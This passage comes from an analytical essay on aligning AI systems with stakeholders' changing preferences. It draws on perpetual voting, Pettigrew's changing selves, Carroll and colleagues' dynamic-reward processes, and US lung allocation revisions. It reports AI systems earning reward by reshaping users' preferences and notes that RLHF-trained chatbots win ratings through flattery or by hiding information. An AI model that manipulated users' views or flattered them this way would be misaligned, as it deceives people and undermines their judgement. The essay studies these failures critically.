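| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 v. 0 | French |

After week 5, everyone's weight is back at 1 and the cycle repeats, with French food chosen 60% of the time. The rule doesn't need fixed groups or a fixed menu, because the weights depend only on who got their way. It also works when preferences change, though its choices then depend on people's past luck as well as what they want now.

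Lackner compared eight such rules on three requirements. A rule should give groups their proportional share when preferences stay the same. Unanimous decisions shouldn't affect later ones, or someone could manipulate the outcome by adding uncontroversial items to the agenda. And there should be a limit on how many times in a row anyone can lose. Only Perpetual Consensus met all three. Its guaranteed limit is $(n^2+3n)/4$ decisions for $n$ voters, which is 10 for the five friends but 2,575 for 100 stakeholders, so it means little in a large group. Another rule, Perpetual Reset, has a limit of $2n-2$, or 198 for 100 stakeholders, but isn't proportional. *Perpetual Voting* (2021), a follow-up to Lackner's paper, shows that simpler rules, whose weights depend only on a voter's number of wins or only on her losses, can meet at most one of the basic requirements.

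Perpetual Consensus also rewards people for hiding their support for an option that will win anyway. Suppose all five friends want pizza in the first week. If they all say so, each has 1 deducted and their weights end up unchanged. If one of the supporters of Indian food pretends to dislike pizza, pizza still wins, but the other four have 1.25 deducted and end up at 0.75 each, while her weight rises to 2. The next week, Indian food beats French by 2.75 to 2.25.

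Lackner's basic model also assumes that the same people vote every time, but few stakeholder groups could achieve this. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates for absent voters. A fitted model of each stakeholder, like those that vote at 412 Food Rescue, could fill this role as long as someone keeps it up to date.

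Taking turns conflicts with consistency because it deliberately decides the same case differently in different weeks. This is harmless for the friends, since whoever loses one Friday will still be there for her turn. In kidney allocation, only the stakeholders take turns. If the hospital favours life-years this month and parents the next, a parent who dies in the first month doesn't benefit from the change. A lottery with fixed 60:40 odds would at least give similar patients the same chance whatever the date. Turn-taking suits food donations better, because a pantry that misses out on Monday can receive the next delivery. The volunteers and staff at 412 Food Rescue already wanted the time since an organisation's last donation to count.

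## Whose preferences count after they have changed

A hospital that gives less weight to older survey answers favors its stakeholders' latest preferences, which may be a mistake. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one, the average of the two, or neither. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed.

Suppose a stakeholder is asked in March, and again in September, which of the same two patients should receive a kidney. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from it and has waited one year. Patient B would gain 12 years and has waited eight. In March she weights each year of life gained at 0.10 and each year of waiting at 0.05, so A wins by 2.05 to 1.60. By September her weights are 0.05 and 0.20, and B wins by 2.20 to 1.20.

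She may have changed her answers because she learned over the summer that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, so B may die before another kidney comes. Or she may have been tired in September and looked mainly at waiting times to finish the survey sooner. Her answers could be identical either way, because fatigue and a settled judgement look alike in choice data.

### Five candidates

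| Preference that decides | If she learned new facts | If she was tired |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | A, ignoring what she learned | A, probably still her view |
| Latest | B, her considered view | B, following a shortcut |
| Average of the two | B, by 1.90 to 1.63 | B, by the same margin |
| After reflection | Probably B | Probably A |
| None: the most life-years wins | A | A |
| None: the longest wait wins | B | B |

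Following the earliest preference works better if the developer asks the stakeholder about her aims as well as her rankings. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: passing wants, goals that are means to an end, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. In March the stakeholder may have favoured life-years because she wanted to prevent early deaths. If the dialysis figures convinced her that long waits are the greater danger, her aim has not changed, and applying it to the new facts gives B. But if she did not care about fairness to people in the queue until the summer, nothing in her March answers leads to B.

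Averaging her March and September weights picks B, whatever caused the change. Her September weights separate the two patients more widely, so A would win only if the March answers got more than about 69% of the weight. This is the scale problem again, within one person, and fatigue can make it worse, because predictable answers have more influence on the average regardless of how carefully she thought about them. If her shortcut makes her more predictable when she is tired, the average leans towards her tired answers. If she clicks at random instead, those answers hardly count.

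The preference after reflection gives the most plausible result in both cases. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, mentions theories of well-being that count only a person's fully informed desires, or those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". A hospital could approximate this by asking the stakeholder again when she is rested and has the dialysis figures in front of her. But nobody can observe what she would prefer with full information, and there may be no single answer, because her preference might depend on whether she first talked to surgeons about survival or first met patients on dialysis.

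Keswani and colleagues suggest that when people's preferences aren't well formed yet, developers could keep showing them cases and align the system with the preferences that eventually form. This assumes that their preferences will settle. Answering more questions also tires people, so a developer who waits for stable answers may get them from people who have stopped reading the cases.

A standard that doesn't rest on preferences avoids the problem of changing preferences, because it gives the same patient the kidney whatever the stakeholder prefers at the time. However, somebody has to choose the standard, and it will match her March view if it maximises life-years or her September view if it follows the queue. Such a standard is easier to defend as a limit on what preferences may decide, like the rule in Freedman and colleagues' algorithm that no preference could reduce the number of transplants.

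### Desires people have given up

Philosophers have mostly discussed changing preferences in decisions about one's own life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) quotes two well-known statements of the problem. Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his continuing to want it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Richard Brandt wrote in 1992 that we would find it strange if someone decided what to do for himself based partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Brandt used this as an argument against the kind of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy desires, since it seems unable to explain why counting past desires is strange.

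According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit thought we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Luper doubts Parfit's argument for this. Bruckner's *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* argues that satisfying a desire someone has lost can still be good for her. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk published by the University of Oxford, argues that people who equate well-being with satisfied desires can't accept this, even for desires that, like Parfit's, weren't conditional on the person continuing to have them.

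Most of this dispute is about what makes a person's life go well, so it is of limited use here. A stakeholder who ranks patients is choosing for others. Her own life needn't go any better if patient A gets the kidney, so a ranking she has abandoned is more like a withdrawn vote than an unfulfilled ambition.

Parfit's remark about conditions is still useful, because a developer can ask whether a stakeholder wants her answer to stand if she later changes her mind. Most people would probably say no, but some have reasons to say yes. Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity once he retires. He wants to sign, although he expects that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. A surgeon might likewise want the hospital to hold her to a rule she chose before she met the patients. Such cases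 are probably the best argument for following an earlier preference, and the argument depends on the person having foreseen the change.

### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values change should decide as if she were a group, with her selves at different times as its members. In simplified form, she should choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_s P_a(s) \sum_i \alpha_i U_i(s),$$

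where $P_a(s)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if she does $a$, $U_i(s)$ is how much self $i$ values that outcome, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on that self. In these terms, Brandt's view is that every past self has a weight of zero. Pettigrew disagrees, but he rejects one popular argument against Brandt.

The argument concerns Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values don't matter, he should call one, a conclusion many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill may ignore his new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew answers that Brandt has already told Bill to ignore his old values too, so Bill would have nothing left on which to base a decision.

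Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is keeping him from acting on them, just as temptation can lead someone who cares about her health to eat another chocolate. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who stands in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day and comes to believe in God. On the way home, she is fatally injured in a car accident and calls for a priest. Her values really have changed, and most people would let her act on her new values.

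The tired stakeholder resembles Bill, and the one who studied the dialysis figures resembles Brenda. So on Pettigrew's account, a system that follows the latest preference should still pick A for the tired stakeholder, because she still prefers to rank by life-years. This makes the latest preference a much better candidate, but developers can't use the account directly. Pettigrew notes that someone who defines preferences by choices has to say that temptation changes preferences. A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to choices and has no other evidence has to say the same.

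Pettigrew's own argument for counting past selves rests on sacrifice. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and studying hard so that she could support herself. Then she lost interest in music and won a place to study physics, which she couldn't have done without that earlier work. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother put her own interests aside to educate her and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give her dead grandmother's wish some weight, and Pettigrew thinks it equally reasonable for Blandine to give some weight to what her former self wanted. He also defends an obligation to do so, which grows with the size of the sacrifice and applies only if the benefit was just.

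This gives the March stakeholder hardly any claim, since all she did was answer a survey. Her claim is stronger under another of Pettigrew's examples, in which members of a group take turns being the only one who can make decisions. Whoever is deciding ought to consider what the others want, even if the others have sacrificed nothing. If the hospital overwrites old answers with new ones, a stakeholder's September self is in a similar position, since she decides only because she answered last.

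### Where the comparison with several stakeholders fails

The formula for $V(a)$ treats a person's selves as if they were different people, so it has the same difficulties as a weighted average across people. One is whether one self's utilities can be compared with another's, a question to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter. If the hospital scaled both of the stakeholder's surveys so that the less preferred patient scored 0 and the preferred patient scored 1, equal weights would produce a tie between A and B.

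A later self usually knows what the earlier one knew, and often more, whereas two stakeholders may each know something the other doesn't, which is a reason to listen to both. Pettigrew discusses a related point about people who think values are objectively right or wrong. For them, someone's past values are only past beliefs about what is valuable, and her present beliefs already take those into account, so counting them again would be a mistake. Pettigrew rejects that view of values, but many stakeholders probably do think there are better and worse answers about who should get a kidney. For them, this is a strong reason to prefer the later judgement, unless the later self was too tired to use what she knew.

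It is also unclear how many selves to count for each person. If each survey response counts as a new self, a stakeholder who answers monthly gets twelve votes a year and one who answers annually gets one. The obvious remedy is to give each person a fixed total weight and divide it among her selves, but this doesn't settle whether a view she held for ten years should get more weight than one she has held for a month.

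Stakeholders can also argue with each other and object to the result, whereas the March self can't answer the September self's reasons. Future selves can't be surveyed, and which of them will exist may depend on the decision, but a committee vote doesn't normally create the voters who will judge it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines that you know you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. Following your later preference doesn't help, because each choice produces a self who prefers the other.

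*Hidden Desires* quotes an example from Dorsey about Faith, a pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or take a pill that permanently replaces her ambition with a preference for being an Earth-bound pilot. The pill is the surest way to satisfy her desires. A system rewarded for satisfying users has the same shortcut if it can influence what they want.

### Dynamic-reward decision processes

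*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem formally. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises expected total reward over $H$ steps.

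A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states. Each $\theta$ in this set stands for everything about a person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change the person as well as the world, so the transition probabilities cover both:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

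The same step can now earn different rewards, depending on which $\theta$ is used to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every $\theta$ the person could come to have.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob values each showing at −100, and converted Bob values it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both, and the system shows him conspiracy theories at each of ten steps.

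- If Bob judges each step as he is at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.
- If the original Bob judges all ten steps, it is −1,000.
- If the final Bob judges them, it is +1,000.

The first and third ways of scoring reward the system for converting him. Under step-by-step scoring, conversion yields a net gain after only three steps. You can't tell from the arithmetic that this is wrong because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, if the system showed a stakeholder survival figures that she resented at first and later valued, many people would want it to continue.

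### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to influence |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her first view, and can still reward influence |
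| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her views develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with any influence on her views forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence and limits what the system can do |
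| Privileged reward | One version of her that someone has picked as correct | Requires that choice, and can still reward influence away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could arise | Often allows only inaction |

A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is roughly optimising real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that this creates an incentive to influence people under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers a person with two possible views who can't go back once she has changed. Over a long enough period, the system does better by influencing her if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best it could achieve without it. The system can therefore gain by making her easier to satisfy, even if her new view is no better informed.

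The researchers liken the final-reward objective to standard RLHF, because annotators judge a reply after they have read it. A model can therefore earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is simplified, but it fits chatbots' known tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Initial reward can be unsafe even though a system gains nothing from creating new preferences that it ignores. Carroll and colleagues show this with another case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate it if he became one. A system that optimizes for his original ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system with the same objective keeps him one and reconverts him whenever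 he recovers.

Retraining doesn't necessarily solve this, because people influenced by the system may repeat the influenced view when asked again. This could happen even at a hospital that surveys its staff every year. After five years of working with a rule based on life-years, staff may see life-years as the normal way to choose, so the survey would partly measure the effect of the rule.

Looking only one step ahead protects Bob, since the first showing loses 100 points, but it doesn't protect people from clickbait, which pleases them immediately and later makes them trust the recommendations less. With a longer horizon, the system can take that loss of trust into account, but it also has time for slower kinds of influence, so no horizon is safe in general.

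ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. The system picks an acceptable policy such that no other acceptable policy is better for some versions without being worse for others. This permits influence that all versions welcome, as they might welcome a good tutor's. In Bob's case it permits no influence, because the natural Bob objects to even one showing.

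A hospital would run into this limit at once. If a third patient would gain 22 years and had waited nine, the stakeholder's March and September selves would both choose that patient over A and B. But they disagree between A and B, and the hospital can't respond by doing nothing, because someone has to get the kidney. "Inaction" would have to mean keeping the allocation rule already in use, which favours one of her selves. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice. They also assume that the developer knows all the reward functions and how they change. This strengthens their negative results, because the objectives fail even with that knowledge.

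### Feedback that changes kidney judgements

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people's choices about who should get a kidney change when a supposed AI tells them what they care about. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk read that they cared about patients' life expectancy or about patients' dependants. This feedback was random. They then chose between patients who did better on one of these and worse on the other.

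In the first study, 91 people judged ten pairs, received the assessment and judged the same ten again. Their choices hardly changed. The researchers suspected that people had already settled on a rule, so in the next two studies, with 322 and 369 people, they gave the assessment before any kidney choices. The table shows the average share of choices that favoured life expectancy, with one-sided $p$-values for the comparison with people who got no assessment.

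| What participants read | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you favour life expectancy | 56% ($p$ = 0.056) | 45% ($p$ = 0.15) |
| AI: you favour dependants | 40% ($p$ = 0.31) | 42% ($p$ = 0.67) |
| Expert psychologists: you favour life expectancy | not tested | 60% ($p$ < 0.001) |
| Expert psychologists: you favour dependants | not tested | 42% ($p$ = 0.75) |

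(The reported standard deviations of 10 to 13 points are probably wrong. With so little spread, the 11-point difference in the second study would have been highly significant.)

No AI assessment had a statistically significant effect. Combining the life-expectancy results from all three studies gives a one-sided $p$ of about 0.03, so a small effect is plausible, but the assessments about dependants show no sign of one. The evidence that random feedback can move these judgements comes mainly from the assessment credited to psychologists, which raised the share by 20 points. People may trust psychologists more than AI on such matters, or the word "expert" may have caused the effect. Participants who now use chatbots every day might react differently.

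In the second study, Chan and colleagues also asked some participants, before they chose, whether they agreed with the assessment. Those who rejected it tended to choose against it. They may have been defying the assessment, or they may have rejected it because they already held the opposite view.

The psychologists' result suggests that showing stakeholders a model of their own preferences, as Lee and colleagues did with the food-donation system, could shift the answers that developers later use for retraining. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people received false reports of their own beliefs, and the effect lasted especially long if they then explained the position they had supposedly taken. So a hospital that wants to know why someone's answer changed should ask for her reasons before showing her any prediction.

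### Roles and limits on influence

If a system can change what people prefer, satisfying their preferences is a doubtful goal for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that a system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which the people concerned should agree on. An allocation system might have to treat similar patients alike, ignore wealth and give reasons for its decisions. It would keep following these norms even if one stakeholder's preferences changed because they were tired.

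Such norms do not settle the choice between A and B, since giving an organ to the patient who gains most and respecting the queue are both reasonable norms for the role. Stakeholders would have to negotiate which norm takes priority, and their views could change during or after the negotiation. Even so, fatigue should distort their views less in a slow discussion than at the end of a 60-question survey.

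Kanwal and Tran keep preferences at the centre but treat alignment as a problem of controlling the system's influence on how people's preferences develop. In their view, this development should be coherent, rest on sound information and be something people endorse on reflection. It should also limit manipulation and leave people able to act under uncertainty.

The stakeholder who learned about dialysis seems to meet these conditions. The tired one fails at least one of them if she wouldn't endorse her September ranking after a night's sleep. The conditions can also conflict. A developer who values coherence might treat a sudden change like Brenda's as a fault, even though she endorses it. Meeting all five conditions still wouldn't determine which patient gets the kidney. The approach could protect how stakeholders form their views, but the hospital would still need a way to combine those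 views.

### Who decides which changes are legitimate

Someone has to judge whether a stakeholder's new preference came from sound information or manipulation, and whoever judges gains power over the system's objective. A hospital manager who dislikes the September answers could attribute them to fatigue. Keswani and colleagues warn that users would lose trust in a system that ignored legitimate changes, so discarding every change isn't neutral either.

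Carroll and colleagues largely accept the objection. ParetoUD was their attempt to avoid judging which influence is legitimate. Where it leaves inaction as the only option, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all, which is itself a value judgement. But they argue that developers who treat preferences as fixed don't avoid the problem, because their training methods then determine the answer without anyone having considered the question. They also point out that people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of the best way to do it. Developers might likewise aim for acceptable compromises instead of an optimum, as societies do in voting despite Arrow's theorem.

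Kanwal and Tran give examples of institutions that already make such judgements. Schools try to teach children fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to reduce people's desire to smoke. Rules on informed consent distinguish a patient's own wishes from those formed under coercion or illness. These precedents show that the judgement is possible and sometimes widely accepted. They are less reassuring when a private developer makes the judgement, because the public may never have debated its influence on users.

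Another reply is to let the person herself decide. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government "nudge", which steers people's choices without forcing them, is legitimate if the people it affects judge it to be. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Sunstein. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values changed, as the converted Bob would.

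Pettigrew looks for another test, based on his account of a person as a group of selves, which could count Bob's views from both before and after the change. That is fairer to the original Bob, but it returns the decision to whoever sets the weights. In the ten-step example, the two Bobs' totals of −1,000 and +1,000 cancel out if they count equally, and any other weighting favours the Bob who is given more weight.

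For kidney allocation, it seems more practical to judge how a preference changed than whether the new view is right. A hospital could say in advance that it will accept a changed answer if the stakeholder had accurate information, gives the same answer again when rested, and stands by it after seeing her old one. These conditions would exclude the ranking made while tired and keep the informed one. The hospital would still not be neutral, because it chooses which accurate information to send. Figures on deaths during dialysis will tend to make people favour patients who have waited longest, while figures on survival after a transplant will tend to make them favour patients who would gain the most years of life.

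## How institutions and AI developers revise their objectives

Anyone who revises an objective has to decide whom to ask, what would justify a change and who can block one. The US transplant system has made these decisions for the score that ranks patients waiting for lungs, and two AI developers have made them for the rules and training of chatbots. None of them was responding to a survey showing that the same people had changed their minds.

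| Objective | Who was asked | How the answers were used | What led to a revision | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung allocation score | A committee and fewer than 200 people from the transplant community | As a guide to the weights | Donor lungs going to patients out of order | The transplant network's Board and the federal government |
| Anthropic's principles for Claude | About 1,000 US adults | To train an experimental model | Staff decisions | Anthropic |
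| OpenAI's Model Spec | More than 1,000 people in several countries | To find disagreements with existing rules | Disagreements that staff accepted | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o's behaviour | Users who rated its replies | As a reward in training | Complaints about flattery | OpenAI |

### Putting weights on a lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. The OPTN (2020) describes the older rules as a classification with hard boundaries, for example between patients inside and outside a circle around the donor hospital. Under the replacement, called continuous distribution, each candidate gets a score that adds up points for several goals, and the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. The OPTN introduced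 continuous distribution for lungs in March 2023.

To set the weights, staff at UNOS, the non-profit that ran the system under contract, first estimated the weights implied by the old rules. They fitted a model to data from thousands of match runs, the ranked lists of candidates for each donated organ. They then asked people for their own priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), in which participants compare two goals at a time and rate how much more important one is on a scale from 1 to 9. If someone says that medical urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as efficient placement, and that survival is three times as important as efficiency, the weights are 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for efficiency. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that match them best.

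The public exercise ran from August to October 2020. According to lung committee minutes published by the OPTN (2020), a member asked whether fewer than 200 respondents could represent the community. Staff replied that the exercise wasn't a formal opinion survey and that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. That is a good answer if the aim is to collect arguments, but the exercise also produced average weights, which depend on who takes part.

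Staff translated the weights into exchange rates, which show how much of one goal offsets a given amount of another.

| Exchange rate | Rules in 2020 | Committee's answers | Community's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of survival after transplant that offset one day less on the waiting list | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Nautical miles that offset one day less on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| Nautical miles that offset one more day of survival after transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

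Here, "a day less on the waiting list" means that a patient is expected to survive one day less without a transplant. Both groups wanted distance to count far less than it did, but they disagreed about how to weigh urgency against survival.

One committee member found the distance figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered using more detailed scenarios, closer to those in the kidney surveys, but thought this format worked less well with patients. Even the simpler format upset some patients, who felt they were playing God.

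### The committee answers again

The minutes also describe the closest thing to a retest in any of these cases. After completing the exercise once, the committee members met to discuss each comparison and were due to repeat it two days later. An update from the OPTN (2021) lists "final" committee weights of 29% for survival on the waiting list and 13% for survival after transplant. The ratio between them is about 2.2, down from 2.8, so the members probably answered again and moved a little towards the community's view.

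This doesn't measure response stability, because the discussion was meant to inform the new answers. The published weights are also group results, so they don't show how many members changed their minds or in which direction. A smaller workgroup had done a version of the exercise in February 2020, but the rounds are hard to compare. Alcorn, who worked on the project, says the OPTN adjusted the exercise and its analysis each time, so a difference between rounds could come from changes to the questions.

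The final weights were not a simple average of anyone's answers either.

| Goal | Committee's final answers | Lung policy before the 2026 change | Lung policy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Access for patients who are biologically hard to match | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
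| Priority for past living donors | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement | 6% | 10% | 15% |

The weight on survival after transplant changed the most, nearly doubling from 13% in the committee's answers to 25% in the policy. Members were asked in 2020 about survival one year after the transplant, while the policy uses expected survival over five years. Several members had said that they would answer differently if asked about the longer period. The 25% may be a better judgement than the 13%, but the two weights apply to different measures of survival.

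In an informal poll, 10 of the 15 members also wanted to remove the priority for past living donors, but the score still includes it. Staff had pointed out that the lung policy would set a precedent for other organs, where this priority matters more.

### Where machine learning comes in

The score is a weighted sum that does not learn from stakeholders' answers once it is in use. Some of its inputs, the expected survival figures, are statistical predictions based on earlier patients. The analysis of the old rules also fitted a model to data, much as a researcher fits a Bradley-Terry model to choices. AHP is a short calculation on stakeholders' answers.

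Analysts used more complex methods, including simulation, when designing the policy. The January 2021 update lists four sets of weights for simulation by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses US transplant data. One set gave 40% of the weight to efficient placement, and another gave 40% to patients who are hard to match. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos and colleagues, describes how a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dealt with the slowness of simulations. The group trained machine-learning models to predict the results and used optimisation to search for promising weights. Some of the same researchers worked on the kidney policy. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) note that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since computer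 simulation arrived in 1995.

These tools can estimate the probable effects of a set of weights, but people chose the weights. In their heart-transplant study, by contrast, Zilberstein and colleagues trained the allocation policy itself to optimize for the averaged preferences.

### Correcting for blood type

People with type O blood can normally receive only type O organs, but they compete for them with patients of every other blood type, who can receive those organs too. After lung allocation changed in 2023, early monitoring showed that type O candidates were getting too few transplants, and in September, about six months after the change, the OPTN gave them more points.

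This correction didn't require anyone to change their values. The committee's answers in 2020 had already implied a boost for type O over type AB candidates equivalent to 1,985 miles. Monitoring patients' results was enough to show that the policy wasn't achieving what its designers wanted, but a change in what stakeholders want would not show up in transplant rates.

The problem was still on the agenda two years later, when the lung committee met to plan better access for type O candidates (OPTN minutes, 2025). Still, the score seems to have helped candidates overall. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since the score was introduced.

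### When organs go out of order

The next revision began with organs that were not allocated in the order set by the score. Organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, are supposed to follow the ranked list, but they sometimes skip candidates, for example to place an organ quickly. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

HRSA thinks new allocation rules make procurement organisations skip patients more often. At a meeting with patient representatives (OPTN, 2025), HRSA staff said compliance in kidney allocation had fallen from 95% to between 75% and 80% after an earlier rule change. They conceded that these figures don't prove the cause. Still, weights can't help a patient who is skipped, and it is reasonable to ask whether people can carry out a policy in practice. But low compliance doesn't show that stakeholders want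 distance to count for more.

In October 2025, the OPTN's Board asked the lung committee to propose changes. The committee considered three ways of giving more points to candidates near the donor hospital. In simulations, the median distance that lungs travelled fell by about 100 nautical miles. The risks included fewer transplants for children and short candidates, and perhaps slightly more deaths on the waiting list. Twelve members voted to make no change until there was more data, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). The vice-chair then asked which option members would pick if the Board insisted on a change. Nine chose to raise the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15%, with a steeper loss of points over long distances, and three abstained.

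Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15% (OPTN, 2025). Out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen almost to its earlier level (OPTN, 2025), but Board members doubted that this would last once monitoring became less close. The committee had wanted another three to six months of data, which would have helped test whether it would.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that every other weight shrank by the same proportion, so two candidates at the same hospital stay in the same order, but candidates at different distances may not. Suppose the nearer of two candidates is rated 0.6 higher on an efficiency scale from 0 to 1, and the other leads by 7 points on everything else. Under the old weights, the efficiency difference was worth 6 points, so the more distant candidate ranked higher by 1 point. If neither patient's health nor efficiency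 rating changes, the new weights make the efficiency difference worth 9 points and reduce the other candidate's lead to 6.6. The nearer candidate then ranks higher by 2.4 points.

### Asking after the decision

The OPTN normally asks for public comments before changing a policy, but the emergency procedure allowed it to ask afterwards. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote in February that candidates still didn't know when their scores would change. The new weights later took effect, and HRSA (2026) invited comments until July 3. The emergency change expires 12 months after taking effect unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

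Many commenters wanted the old weights back and cited a letter signed by 17 patient groups. They objected that the Board had overruled the lung committee and left the public out until the change was in force. A commenter from a rural programme disagreed, reporting that its average distance to donor hospitals had risen from 185 to 681 miles. That comparison is based on 11 transplants before the 2023 policy and 11 after it.

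The committee could advise against the change but couldn't block it, and patients had even less power. According to the OPTN (2026), the Board couldn't hold formal votes in March 2026 because it had fewer patient and donor representatives than legally required.

Any harm from the new weights may take a while to detect. An HRSA representative told the lung committee that data on a change would be available in about two months. That may be long enough to see whether lungs travel less far, but an SRTR representative warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a short period to show a statistically significant difference. Harm could also take other forms, since patients who wait longer may be sicker when they reach surgery.

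### Kidneys on hold

The OPTN has not switched kidney allocation to a composite score. In July 2025, HRSA told it to pause new work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. One kidney committee member objected that the two efforts could proceed at once (OPTN, 2025). HRSA's representatives told patients in August that they couldn't give a date for resuming, and the committee still listed the project as paused in November. It appears not to have restarted in 2026.

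*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reported in April 2022 on the public's priorities for allocating kidneys. If work resumed now, the committee would start from priorities more than four years old. The lung score has since given people a real example to judge, and some may answer differently after seeing it. Repeating the old questions unchanged, alongside any new ones, would show whether they do.

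The kidney committee has also discussed a related decision, whether to ask candidates in advance what kinds of donor kidney they would accept. One member said that people's views may change as they spend longer on dialysis, so they should always be able to revise their answers. The people whose priorities helped to set the composite score's weights have no similar way to revise those priorities.

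### Public votes on Claude's principles

AI developers can change a model's rules without going through a transplant board or a federal agency, and some have asked the public to help. In October 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project published *Collective Constitutional AI*, for which they asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on each other's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

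Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns, and found two here. It then gives each statement a score for agreement across groups,

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2},$$

where $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed and $V_g$ is the number who voted. Suppose 100 people in each group vote on two statements. If 90 people in one group and 40 in the other agree with the first, it scores 0.36. If 65 people in each group agree with the second, it scores 0.42. Both statements have the same total support, but the second ranks higher because neither group rejects it.

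Anthropic turned the highest-scoring statements into principles and used them to train a small version of Claude through constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares pairs of replies against the written principles, and its judgements become training data, so the public did not judge individual replies. Anthropic trained a second model on its own principles for comparison. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

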